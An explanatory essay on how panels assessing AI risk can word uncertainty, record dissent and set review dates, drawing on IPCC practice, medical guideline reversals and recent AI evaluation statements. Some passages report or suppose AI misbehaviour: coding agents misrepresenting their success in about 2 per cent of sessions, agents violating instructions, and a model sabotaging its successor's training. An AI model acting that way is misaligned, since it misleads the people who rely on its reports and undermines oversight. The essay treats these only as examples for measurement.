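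An AI panel could use some of the other advice with little change. Groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, so authors might each write down an estimate before the discussion starts. Readers react differently to a 10 per cent chance of dying than to a 90 per cent chance of surviving, so authors should consider giving both figures. An AI panel could report that a model refused 97 per cent of dangerous requests and answered 3 per cent.

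Bommasani sees the IPCC's standard terms as a way to reflect disagreement honestly without forcing a consensus. The agreement rating can do this, but a likelihood word can't, because a panel could print "about as likely as not" whether every member said 50 per cent or half said 5 per cent and half said 95.

### High confidence in vague claims

The IPCC finished these rules shortly after the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of the world's science academies, published a critical review, *Climate change assessments* (2010), which examined the IPCC's 2007 assessment. At the time, "high confidence" officially meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, and authors were supposed to use it only when they had plenty of evidence.

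The working group on the impacts of climate change expressed high confidence that harvests from rain-fed farming in some African countries "could be reduced by up to 50% by 2020". The reviewers objected that only a small number of unpublished studies supported this, and that "up to" arguably made the claim certain to be true, since even a tiny fall would fit. Another high-confidence claim was that health risks from heatwaves would increase in central and eastern Europe. It gave no date and no assumption about how much the climate would warm, and authors can easily be confident in a statement that nothing could refute.

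The reviewers also found that the working groups were inconsistent in how they expressed certainty. The group on physical science relied mainly on likelihood, the group on impacts used confidence, and the group on reducing emissions used only evidence and agreement. Readers often could not tell whose judgement a rating reflected or how the authors had reached it.

According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010), authors must now rate the evidence and agreement for every key finding and explain the ratings in the chapter, in a "traceable account". Confidence levels no longer have numbers attached, so readers can't mistake them for probabilities. Authors should give probabilities only when the outcome is well defined and there is enough evidence.

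The reviewers also doubted that the IPCC needed both its confidence and likelihood scales. Someone with very high confidence that a pair of fair dice is extremely unlikely to show two sixes could just say that it is extremely unlikely. The IPCC kept both scales, and the statistician David Spiegelhalter supports that choice in Future Earth's *Medium confusion*. Dice are a poor test because everyone knows how they work. We might give a 50 per cent chance both to a fair coin landing heads and to one unknown football team beating another, but a few facts about the teams could change the second figure a lot. AI forecasts are more like the football match, so an AI panel needs to convey both the probability and how firm it is.

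*Confident, likely, or both* notes that the IPCC has not updated its system for wording certainty since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently in the assessment that followed. An AI body that copied the system would need an editor with the authority to enforce it.

### How readers understand "very likely"

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested how 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, 60 per cent of them students, interpreted the IPCC's likelihood words. Each person read 13 sentences based on the 2007 assessment and estimated the probability its authors had in mind. One group saw only the words, and another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third group saw the IPCC's numerical range beside each word, and a fourth saw a narrower range within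 it.

| Term | IPCC's range in 2007 | Median estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Median estimate, numbers beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence gave no numbers, the median reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability. A quarter of readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70 per cent. The IPCC's table of definitions helped only slightly. Printing numbers in the sentence helped more, but the share of estimates outside the IPCC's ranges fell only from 53 to 41 per cent.

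Many people misjudged a range even though it was printed in front of them. Some may have given their own opinion of the climate claim instead of the authors'. The sentences were also hard to read. In one, the authors called it very unlikely that heatwaves would not become more frequent. A panel should avoid such double negatives whether or not it prints numbers.

A much larger survey, described in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), had similar results. It collected almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, readers took the IPCC's probability words to mean something closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. Putting numbers beside the words brought readers' interpretations closer to the IPCC's meaning and made them more alike across languages. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the numbers doubled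 the rate of correct readings for the most extreme words.

Budescu and colleagues also tried redefining the words to match how people already use them. They worked out new cut-offs from American answers and tested them on Australian and British ones. About 40 per cent of those answers fitted the new definitions, compared with 26 per cent for the IPCC's, but most readers would still get the meaning wrong. A panel that wants readers to know the probability therefore has to print it every time it uses one of the words, not only in a table at the front.

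This matters most for rare disasters. A developer that calls a catastrophe "very unlikely" and means 1 in 1,000 might leave some readers thinking of 1 in 3. The IPCC's scale is also too coarse at the bottom for such risks, because "exceptionally unlikely" covers both 1 in 100 and 1 in a million, and few people would respond to those two risks the same way.

### What AI reports let a reader recover

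The 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) states that tests of several new models "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. Readers learn that developers tested for this danger and got inconclusive results, but not how probable the danger is. A weak test can't rule anything out, so the same words could describe a harmless model that developers had barely tested or a dangerous one that they had tested well.

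They also write that "it is plausible that" AI progress will slow or plateau by 2030, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. This covers nearly every possible future, so almost nothing that happens by 2030 could prove it wrong. It is still useful because readers learn that the writers decline to choose among the three. The 2026 edition also uses work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to offer more specific scenarios and forecasts.

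The statement that AI adoption rates "likely remain below 10%" across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America is much better. It gives a quantity, a threshold and a rough location, so someone could check it. It lacks only a probability for "likely", which could mean 66 per cent or 95 per cent.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". "May" is compatible with any probability above zero. The panel also writes that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions. That would be true whether agents disobeyed half the time or once in a billion tasks. The useful part of the sentence is the panel's report of growing evidence that agents already violate instructions.

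Another of the panel's statements cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that agents can do doubled every four to seven months. If this continues, the panel says, agents will "soon" do work that takes programmers days or weeks. A reader can estimate how soon, because going from one day's work to ten takes about 3.3 doublings, or 13 to 23 months. The arithmetic is simple, so nearly all the uncertainty is about whether the trend will continue, and the panel gives no probability for that. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to consider rating a condition and its consequence separately, which would have shown readers where the uncertainty was.

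Readers also can't tell how many of the UN panel's 40 members support any one of these sentences, because the report represents a "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point.

Company reports use similar language. Anthropic's *Risk Report* calls severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely". On the IPCC's scale, that would mean a probability of up to 10 per cent. The number matters more than the word, because many readers would find 8 per cent alarming and 0.01 per cent reassuring.

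### One claim, worded three ways

The UN panel writes that deception by AI systems is "increasingly observed in practice". A panel needs something it can count before it can word this more precisely. Transluce's finding that coding agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of 8,600 real sessions is a good start, but the figure is uncertain in three ways.

If the sessions were independent and the rate was exactly 2 per cent, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 1.7 to 2.3 per cent. The true interval is probably wider, because one person's sessions tend to resemble each other and reviewers can misjudge whether an agent misled its user. More sessions and better checking would reduce this measurement uncertainty.

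The rate could be 1 per cent or 5 among other people, who use different agents for different work. Studying different users would reduce this uncertainty much more than taking a larger sample of the same users.

Developers may train the habit out of next year's agents, or the agents may get better at hiding it, and no study of today's agents can show which will happen.

A panel should state which of these its interval covers. Here are three versions of a claim about coding agents in use today. The ratings and the wider ranges are invented for illustration.

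1. **With a GRADE label:** AI coding agents seriously misrepresent their success in about 2 per cent of ordinary sessions (moderate certainty).
2. **With IPCC terms:** It is likely (66–100%) that AI coding agents seriously misrepresent their success in 1 to 4 per cent of ordinary sessions (limited evidence, medium agreement; medium confidence).
3. **As a probability with an interval:** The chance that an AI coding agent seriously misrepresents its success in an ordinary session is about 2 per cent (90 per cent interval: 0.5 to 6).

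The GRADE version is the easiest to read. The panel lowered its certainty rating by one level, to "moderate", because today's agents may differ from those in the study. But readers can't tell from "moderate" how far the figure could be from the true rate, which might be 3 per cent or 20.

With the IPCC's terms, readers get a range and can see that the evidence is thin and that experts only partly agree. But the sentence then contains four ratings, and a busy official may skip it. "Likely" is also vague, even with its numbers, because the panel could be 67 per cent sure of the range or 99 per cent sure.

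A manager can use the third version directly. In a company that runs 1,000 sessions a month, agents would seriously mislead someone about 20 times a month, probably between 5 and 60. Researchers could also check the estimate later. But the estimate looks like a measurement, even though much of the interval is the panel's judgement, and readers can't see how little evidence supports it.

The third version is probably best for most claims, with the GRADE label and a short reason added: "about 2 per cent of ordinary sessions (90 per cent interval: 0.5 to 6; moderate certainty, because agents have changed since the study)". This works only if the panel explains elsewhere how it arrived at the interval.

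None of these versions keeps the word "increasingly". One study can't show a trend, and people may be observing more deception only because more of them are looking for it. A panel should leave the word out until somebody repeats the count in a comparable way.

### When to give no number

A panel should not assign a probability to an event it can't define. To estimate "the probability that AI causes a catastrophe", it must specify a threshold for catastrophe, a date and a way to decide whether AI was the cause.

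A panel should avoid giving a single number when its members' estimates come from incompatible views of how AI works. It can report the spread of estimates instead, as Saeri and colleagues did, and label them as opinion.

Applying the IPCC's rules strictly would rule out many numerical probabilities, since confidence in most claims about unprecedented AI risks is low. That would be too cautious for a well-defined event with very severe consequences. If experts give no probability, officials will supply their own, and some will assume the risk is zero. The InterAcademy reviewers recommended formal methods for collecting experts' probabilities where practical. They warned that informal methods, especially those designed to reach consensus, often give too little weight to extreme outcomes.

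Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors who withhold a number to explain what drives the outcome and which indicators matter. A panel could do the same when assessing whether a model would sabotage the training of its successor. It might print "limited evidence, low agreement", then list what would make sabotage more likely, such as giving models control of training runs with little human review, and what developers should watch for, such as unexplained changes to training data.

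## Keeping contested questions open: dissent, review dates and withdrawal

A panel's carefully worded claim can still be wrong, or go out of date within a few months. Premature closure means declaring a question settled before the evidence settles it. Doctors use the term when a colleague stops considering other diagnoses as soon as one seems to fit.

In a well-known example, specialists widely believed for about thirty years from the mid-1950s that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller traces this agreement to several unrelated causes. In 1954 a prominent scientist published a paper that seemed to refute the rival theory that bacteria caused ulcers. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Drug companies had little reason to back a theory that pointed to a single course of antibiotics, because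 they sold antacids that patients took for years. These causes all happened to favor the wrong theory, so no one had to conspire to sustain it. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and then cured himself, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

### When agreement indicates knowledge

Most people who read an expert statement can't check it for themselves. Miller argues that they should trust the experts' agreement only when shared knowledge is the best explanation for it. The experts might instead be right by luck, share a bias, or have agreed for reasons unrelated to the truth. For example, geneticists who wrote a 1956 report on radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences hid major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and they thought the public could not cope with uncertainty.

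Miller gives three conditions that make these other explanations less likely:

- **Shared standards.** The experts mean the same thing by their main terms and accept the same kinds of evidence. At a 1994 UN conference in Cairo, governments agreed on "reproductive rights" and "family planning" partly because each could interpret the words in its own way.
- **Independent lines of evidence.** Studies that use different methods appear to support the same conclusion.
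- **Social diversity.** The people who agree have different backgrounds, employers and interests.

Miller defends the last condition, social diversity, with an imaginary case. Suppose every kind of study found that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and you then learned that tobacco companies had helped fund all of them. The evidence would look as varied as before, but you would trust it much less. *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, by Miller, reports a reply from another philosopher, Jacob Stegenga, that rigorous methods of assessing evidence can guard against this problem without social diversity. That may be true of a mature field, but AI evaluation has few tested methods for assessing evidence, so its panels need social diversity.

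John Beatty and Alfred Moore argue that members of a group can reject a claim and still accept it as the group's position because the discussion was good enough. Showing the minority view then makes the result more credible, they argue, because readers can see that the claim survived a serious challenge and that even its opponents thought they got a fair hearing. Kosolosky and Van Bouwel (2014), in *Explicating different ways of consensus making*, object that this asks too much, because minorities are often unwilling to give in and sometimes no position has a majority. A panel can allow for this by printing whether its dissenters accept the process, the conclusion, both or neither.

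Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that a little dissent can make agreement stronger evidence than unanimity would be, because when everyone endorses a claim, they may simply have followed the majority. In an invented example, 20 experts consider a claim that is as likely to be true as false, and each has an 85 per cent chance of judging it correctly. There is a 10 per cent chance that they all follow the chair, who is no more accurate than the rest. If they judge independently, all 20 will be right only about 4 per cent of the time, so a unanimous vote in favour makes it about 74 per cent likely that they followed the chair. The claim is then about 89 per cent likely to be true. A vote of 17 to 3 in favour rules out that they all followed the chair, and makes the claim almost certain.

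Real experts make some of the same errors, so a split vote never proves this much. Dellsén also limits the argument to questions that experts could plausibly get wrong, which include most questions about AI risk.

### Do the Network's members know what they agree on?

Miller's conditions can be applied to the International Network's July 2026 guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). (NAAIMES is the Network's own abbreviation.)

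Most technical terms in the guidance's glossary have one clear meaning, but preregistration does not. The glossary calls it best practice, though the main text gives no advice on it. The glossary describes evaluators approving their experiments and draft reports before they start work on the model. They could do this in private. Other researchers use the word for filing a plan in a dated repository, and the June 2026 Delphi reached no consensus on a readiness practice that included public registration. A reader could therefore think that ten governments support a practice on which the wider field is divided.

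The evidence is less independent than the list of members suggests, so agreement among the ten members is worth less than ten separate findings. The guidance builds mainly on an American draft, and in February NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) had already described the members' agreement as reflecting many of the efforts of NIST's own AI centre. At least 11 of the 27 works in the July bibliography come from members' own institutes or governments, and one researcher co-wrote seven of the 27.

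The members come from five continents, but all are government bodies with an interest in AI adoption. The Network says its guidance is meant to support "trusted adoption", and NIST adds that the US takes part to promote innovation and "reflect American values". These interests could help explain why the Network started with cheap automated tests, but they don't explain the rule against tuning on the final test items. That rule tends to lower scores and rests on basic statistics, so readers can trust it whoever signed it. The suggested size of the tuning set is supported mainly by the members' agreement.

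### How often medicine changed its mind

Medical researchers have measured how often accepted practices turn out to be wrong. *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), by Vinay Prasad and colleagues, reviewed ten years of original articles in the New England Journal of Medicine and found 363 that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40 per cent) contradicted the practice, 138 (38 per cent) supported it, and the rest were inconclusive. In 2019, Prasad and another team reported 396 reversals among about 3,000 randomised trials in three leading journals.

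These figures show that a practice can be standard for years without good evidence. They don't show that 40 per cent of medicine is wrong, because researchers tend to test practices they already doubt and journal editors like surprising results.

Hormone replacement therapy is the best-known case. By the early 1990s, several large observational studies had found that women who took hormones after menopause had roughly 40 to 50 per cent less heart disease. Hormones also improved cholesterol levels, which offered a plausible mechanism. In 1992 the American College of Physicians advised all women to consider preventive hormone therapy. But women who chose hormones tended to be healthier and better off to begin with. Because the observational studies shared this weakness, they were closer to one line of evidence than to the many they appeared to be.

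The first large warning came in 1998, when a trial of 2,763 women with heart disease found no overall benefit. The American Heart Association took until 2001 to advise against starting hormones to protect such women. In July 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of 16,608 mostly healthy women, stopped its test of combined hormones early. For every 10,000 women treated for a year, there were seven more coronary events, eight more strokes, eight more invasive breast cancers and five fewer hip fractures.

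Doctors then overcorrected, and many younger women with severe symptoms gave up hormones even though the women in the trial were 63 on average. Later analyses suggested that the balance of risks was better for women who started soon after menopause, and in November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration began removing most of its strongest warnings. A panel that withdraws a recommendation therefore also needs to set a date for reviewing the withdrawal.

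### How long guidelines last

Guidelines that were correct when issued can also go out of date. In 2001, Paul Shekelle and colleagues checked 17 guidelines from a US government agency against newer evidence. Seven needed a major update, six needed a minor one, and three were clearly still valid. They estimated that a tenth of such guidelines would be out of date after 3.6 years and half after 5.8 years, and advised a review every three years.

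Later work suggests that three years is too long. Laura Martínez García and colleagues followed recommendations from Spanish guidelines and reported in 2014 that about one in five was out of date after three years. Systematic reviews age similarly. Kaveh Shojania and colleagues found in 2007 that half of their sample of 100 reviews had a signal that they needed updating within 5.5 years, but for 23 per cent the signal came within two years, and for 7 per cent it had come before publication.

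A living guideline is an attempt to fix this. Staff keep searching for new studies, sometimes every week, and the panel revises single recommendations instead of waiting to redo the whole document. Organisers usually reserve this for questions where a decision depends on the answer, the current evidence is uncertain and new studies are on the way. Staff add each new study to the analysis, and the panel reconvenes if the result could alter the certainty rating or the direction or strength of the advice. A safety warning or a new treatment can also trigger a review.

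WHO's guideline on drugs for covid-19 shows the benefit of revisiting recommendations. In January 2022 WHO conditionally recommended the antibody sotrovimab for patients with mild illness at high risk of going to hospital. That September it strongly recommended against the drug, because laboratory tests had found that it barely neutralised the variants then in circulation, although no new trial had shown it failing in patients. The trial behind the earlier advice had been sound, but the virus had changed. AI panels will face the same problem whenever developers replace the models that a study tested.

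Living guidelines take a lot of resources to maintain and can exhaust their panel members. An AI consensus body could maintain one for a few claims about what leading models can do, and review the rest on a fixed schedule.

### Eight agreements and five open questions

The AI statement that did most to keep questions open is the Network's from February 2026, which members drew up after their San Diego meeting. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight areas of agreement:

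- decide what an evaluation is for before developing or running it;
- report methods openly enough for others to repeat the work;
- match the elicitation and settings to the purpose;
- check quality at the design and results stages, even with limited resources;
- describe each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists;
- report uncertainty, and design tests that reflect real use;
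- consider different languages and cultures.

It also listed five open questions, which came from discussions between members and the AI industry. The table shows what had happened to each by late 2026.

| Open question in February | What the Network or a member has published since | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Should evaluations use a "risk model", a theory of how the thing measured could lead to harm? | The July guidance suggests threat models as one way to justify a benchmark that measures its target only indirectly | Whether every evaluation of risk needs one |
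| What should evaluators prioritise? | France: start from the decision the work will inform, and run light tests first | Which parts of the guidance a poor evaluator can skip |
| What information should evaluators share? | Canada: share as much as possible by default, and withhold dangerous details | How much of a test set to keep secret |
| How flexible should report templates be? | Canada: flexible enough to cover many kinds of evaluation | How flexible that is in practice |
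| How should evaluators test whole AI systems? | Singapore: a step-by-step process | How to compare results between systems, among other gaps |

Three members published answers to the open list within five months, and AISI summarised them in July. Each answer is only one member's view, and AISI did not declare any of the five questions closed. The Network's guidance, published the same month as France's answer, still describes the choice of priorities for evaluators with few resources as an open question.

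Risk models have received the least visible attention. AISI's July summary includes no answer on them, but Canada's institute, writing for the AAIMES Network, refers readers to a post by the EU AI Office's safety unit on the risks an evaluation is testing for. The AI Office has also worked on priorities, co-writing an article in *Science* about how evaluations can inform people about risk without becoming too burdensome, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026).

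Canada's institute explains why hiding a small set of questions may not be enough. Developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones and train on those, so evaluators may have to withhold a large share. The institute also warns that rigid templates could encourage gaming, but this mostly restates the February problem rather than solving it.

Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises evaluators to use a system as its customers would, with its real tools, filters and memory, but isolated from live services. For an agent, they should score both the result and how the agent reached it, and check whether it did what it claims to have done. Where no general pass mark exists, they can name failures that are never acceptable and compare everything else with an earlier version or with human performance. The paper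 ends, as more AI guidance should, by listing its own evidence gaps: benchmarks for particular industries, comparable results, and reliable ways to analyse long logs.

The February statement also gave a reason for each open question. In one case, it recorded that members agreed evaluators should test whole systems but did not agree on how. This is much more informative than saying only that "further research is needed".

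It left out several things a reader would want:

- **Grades.** All eight agreements appear with equal confidence, although the case for reporting uncertainty is much older and better tested than the case for any particular way of reflecting real use.
- **Dissent by member.** Attendees did not agree on how flexible templates should be, but the statement doesn't say who wanted what. Nine members might have agreed against one, or they might have split evenly.
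- **A review date.** The UK promised more detailed guidance later in the year, but nobody undertook to revisit the eight agreements.

Members also described the agreement differently. NIST called it "preliminary" and limited it to automated evaluations, while the UK version includes neither qualification. The July guidance then dropped the separate list of open questions. It still includes several, such as how to measure evaluation awareness that a model doesn't express, but readers have to search the text for them.

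### Fourteen months at the top of FrontierMath

AI findings can become outdated much faster than medical ones. In July 2025, when Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath benchmark, the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch had revised the tier in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but by September 2026 AI had solved every problem in it.

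A panel that wrote in July 2025 that models could solve almost no problems of this difficulty would have been right. With a three-year review cycle, that claim would stay in the published statement until July 2028.

Shekelle and colleagues' three-year interval is about half the time it took for half of their guidelines to go out of date. The same proportion of 14 months is seven months. This is a crude estimate from one benchmark in an area of unusually fast progress, but it suggests reviewing claims about the limits of AI at least twice a year. Other claims last longer, so a panel should set an expiry date for each one. The periods here are suggestions:

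| Type of claim | Expires after | Events that force an earlier review |
|---|---|---|
| No current model can do a certain task | Six months | A new leading model, or a better way of eliciting the ability |
| A named model misbehaves at a certain rate | A year, or when the developer changes the model | New tools, different safeguards or a serious incident |
| A benchmark is a good measure of an ability | A year | Scores near the maximum, leaked questions or widespread cheating |
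| A basic statistical or record-keeping practice is sound | Three years | A study showing that it misleads people |

Readers should stop relying on an expired claim unless someone has renewed it. If missing a review has no consequence, a busy panel will miss it. For most claims, two people could handle the renewal in a day or so by checking for new models, studies and incidents, and call the panel together only if they find something.

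### Minority statements and withdrawal

A minority statement should be short and give the exact sentence the dissenters reject, their reasons, and the evidence that would persuade them. Dang (2023) argues in *Minority Reports* that a minority report helps readers understand the majority's view by showing what the majority rejected. It also lets a dissenter stay in the group. The Many Smiles Collaboration, in which 21 laboratories tested whether smiling makes people happier, included both believers and sceptics and agreed from the start that dissenters could publish their objections. The disagreements turned out to be small enough to describe in the main paper.

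Without a way to record dissent, a group may drop whatever it can't agree on. Dang gives the example of the IPCC's fourth assessment, which left out part of the sea level rise from melting polar ice sheets because contributors could not agree how large it would be. The resulting projection was too low. AI panels could make the same mistake with extreme risks. Government members may find it awkward to dissent by name, but a panel could at least publish the number who disagreed.

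The majority should also write down what would change its mind, before anyone knows the results, so that critics know which studies to run. Suppose a panel advises that developers can skip a human uplift study if a model scores below a certain level on a biology benchmark. The panel could promise to suspend this advice if another team's elicitation raises such a model's score above that level, or if such a model substantially helps novices in a trial.

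Some claims will fail before they expire, and the panel needs a procedure for that:

1. Anyone can submit evidence against a claim, and the organisers reply publicly within a month.
2. If the evidence is serious, they mark the claim "under review" straight away.
3. A small group decides whether to keep, change or withdraw the claim. Most of its members did not write the original.
4. The old text stays online with the date of withdrawal and the reason.
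5. The organisers write to regulators, companies and standards bodies that rely on the claim.

The last step matters because contradicted claims remain in other people's documents. Athina Tatsioni and colleagues examined how articles cited two famous studies that had linked vitamin E to less heart disease. In 2005, five years after a large trial contradicted the studies, half of the articles citing them were still favourable.

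Version numbers would help as well. The Network tells evaluators to number each version of a test so that readers can tell which version produced a result. Its own guidance has no version number, although a Singaporean framework in its bibliography had reached version 1.5 by May 2026.

### When dissent becomes an excuse for delay

The main danger in publishing disagreement is that people who oppose action will use it. Dang cites evidence that even modest scientific dissent reduces public support for environmental policy. Miller cites the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who argue that political actors outside climate science manufactured much of the doubt about it. The EU requires state-of-the-art evaluations, and an AI company's lawyers could similarly point to five open questions in the February statement to argue that there is no state of the art.

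Hiding dissent is a poor defence because it tends to come out. In 1997 the organisers of NIH's mammography panel announced a consensus, and two panel members dissented within weeks. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, whose work Miller reviews, also argue that demanding a united front sets a standard science can rarely meet. If the public comes to believe that experts must all agree before anyone acts, a single dissenter is enough to block action.

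It would be safer for panels to publish all dissent from their members than to try to screen out dissent that does more harm than good. They could publish it with the members' conflicts of interest and the number who support it. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner propose a test for harmful dissent, which Miller also describes. Dissent is harmful if wrongly rejecting the claim would have severe consequences, the dissenting research breaks established standards, it protects producers from risk at the public's expense, and the risks to producers and to the public fall on different people. This test would be hard to use in AI evaluation at present because the field has few established standards.

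A better protection is for a panel to print an interim instruction beside each open question, saying what to do until it is settled. The philosopher Kirstin Borgerson argues that interested parties have less to gain from manufacturing doubt if everyone accepts that action requires less certainty than knowledge does. The Network came close when it wrote that evaluators should test whole systems even though nobody has settled how. It could have added that, until there is an agreed method, developers should use the best available one and publish their reasons for choosing it. A company could then dispute the method but not use the open question as a reason to skip the test.
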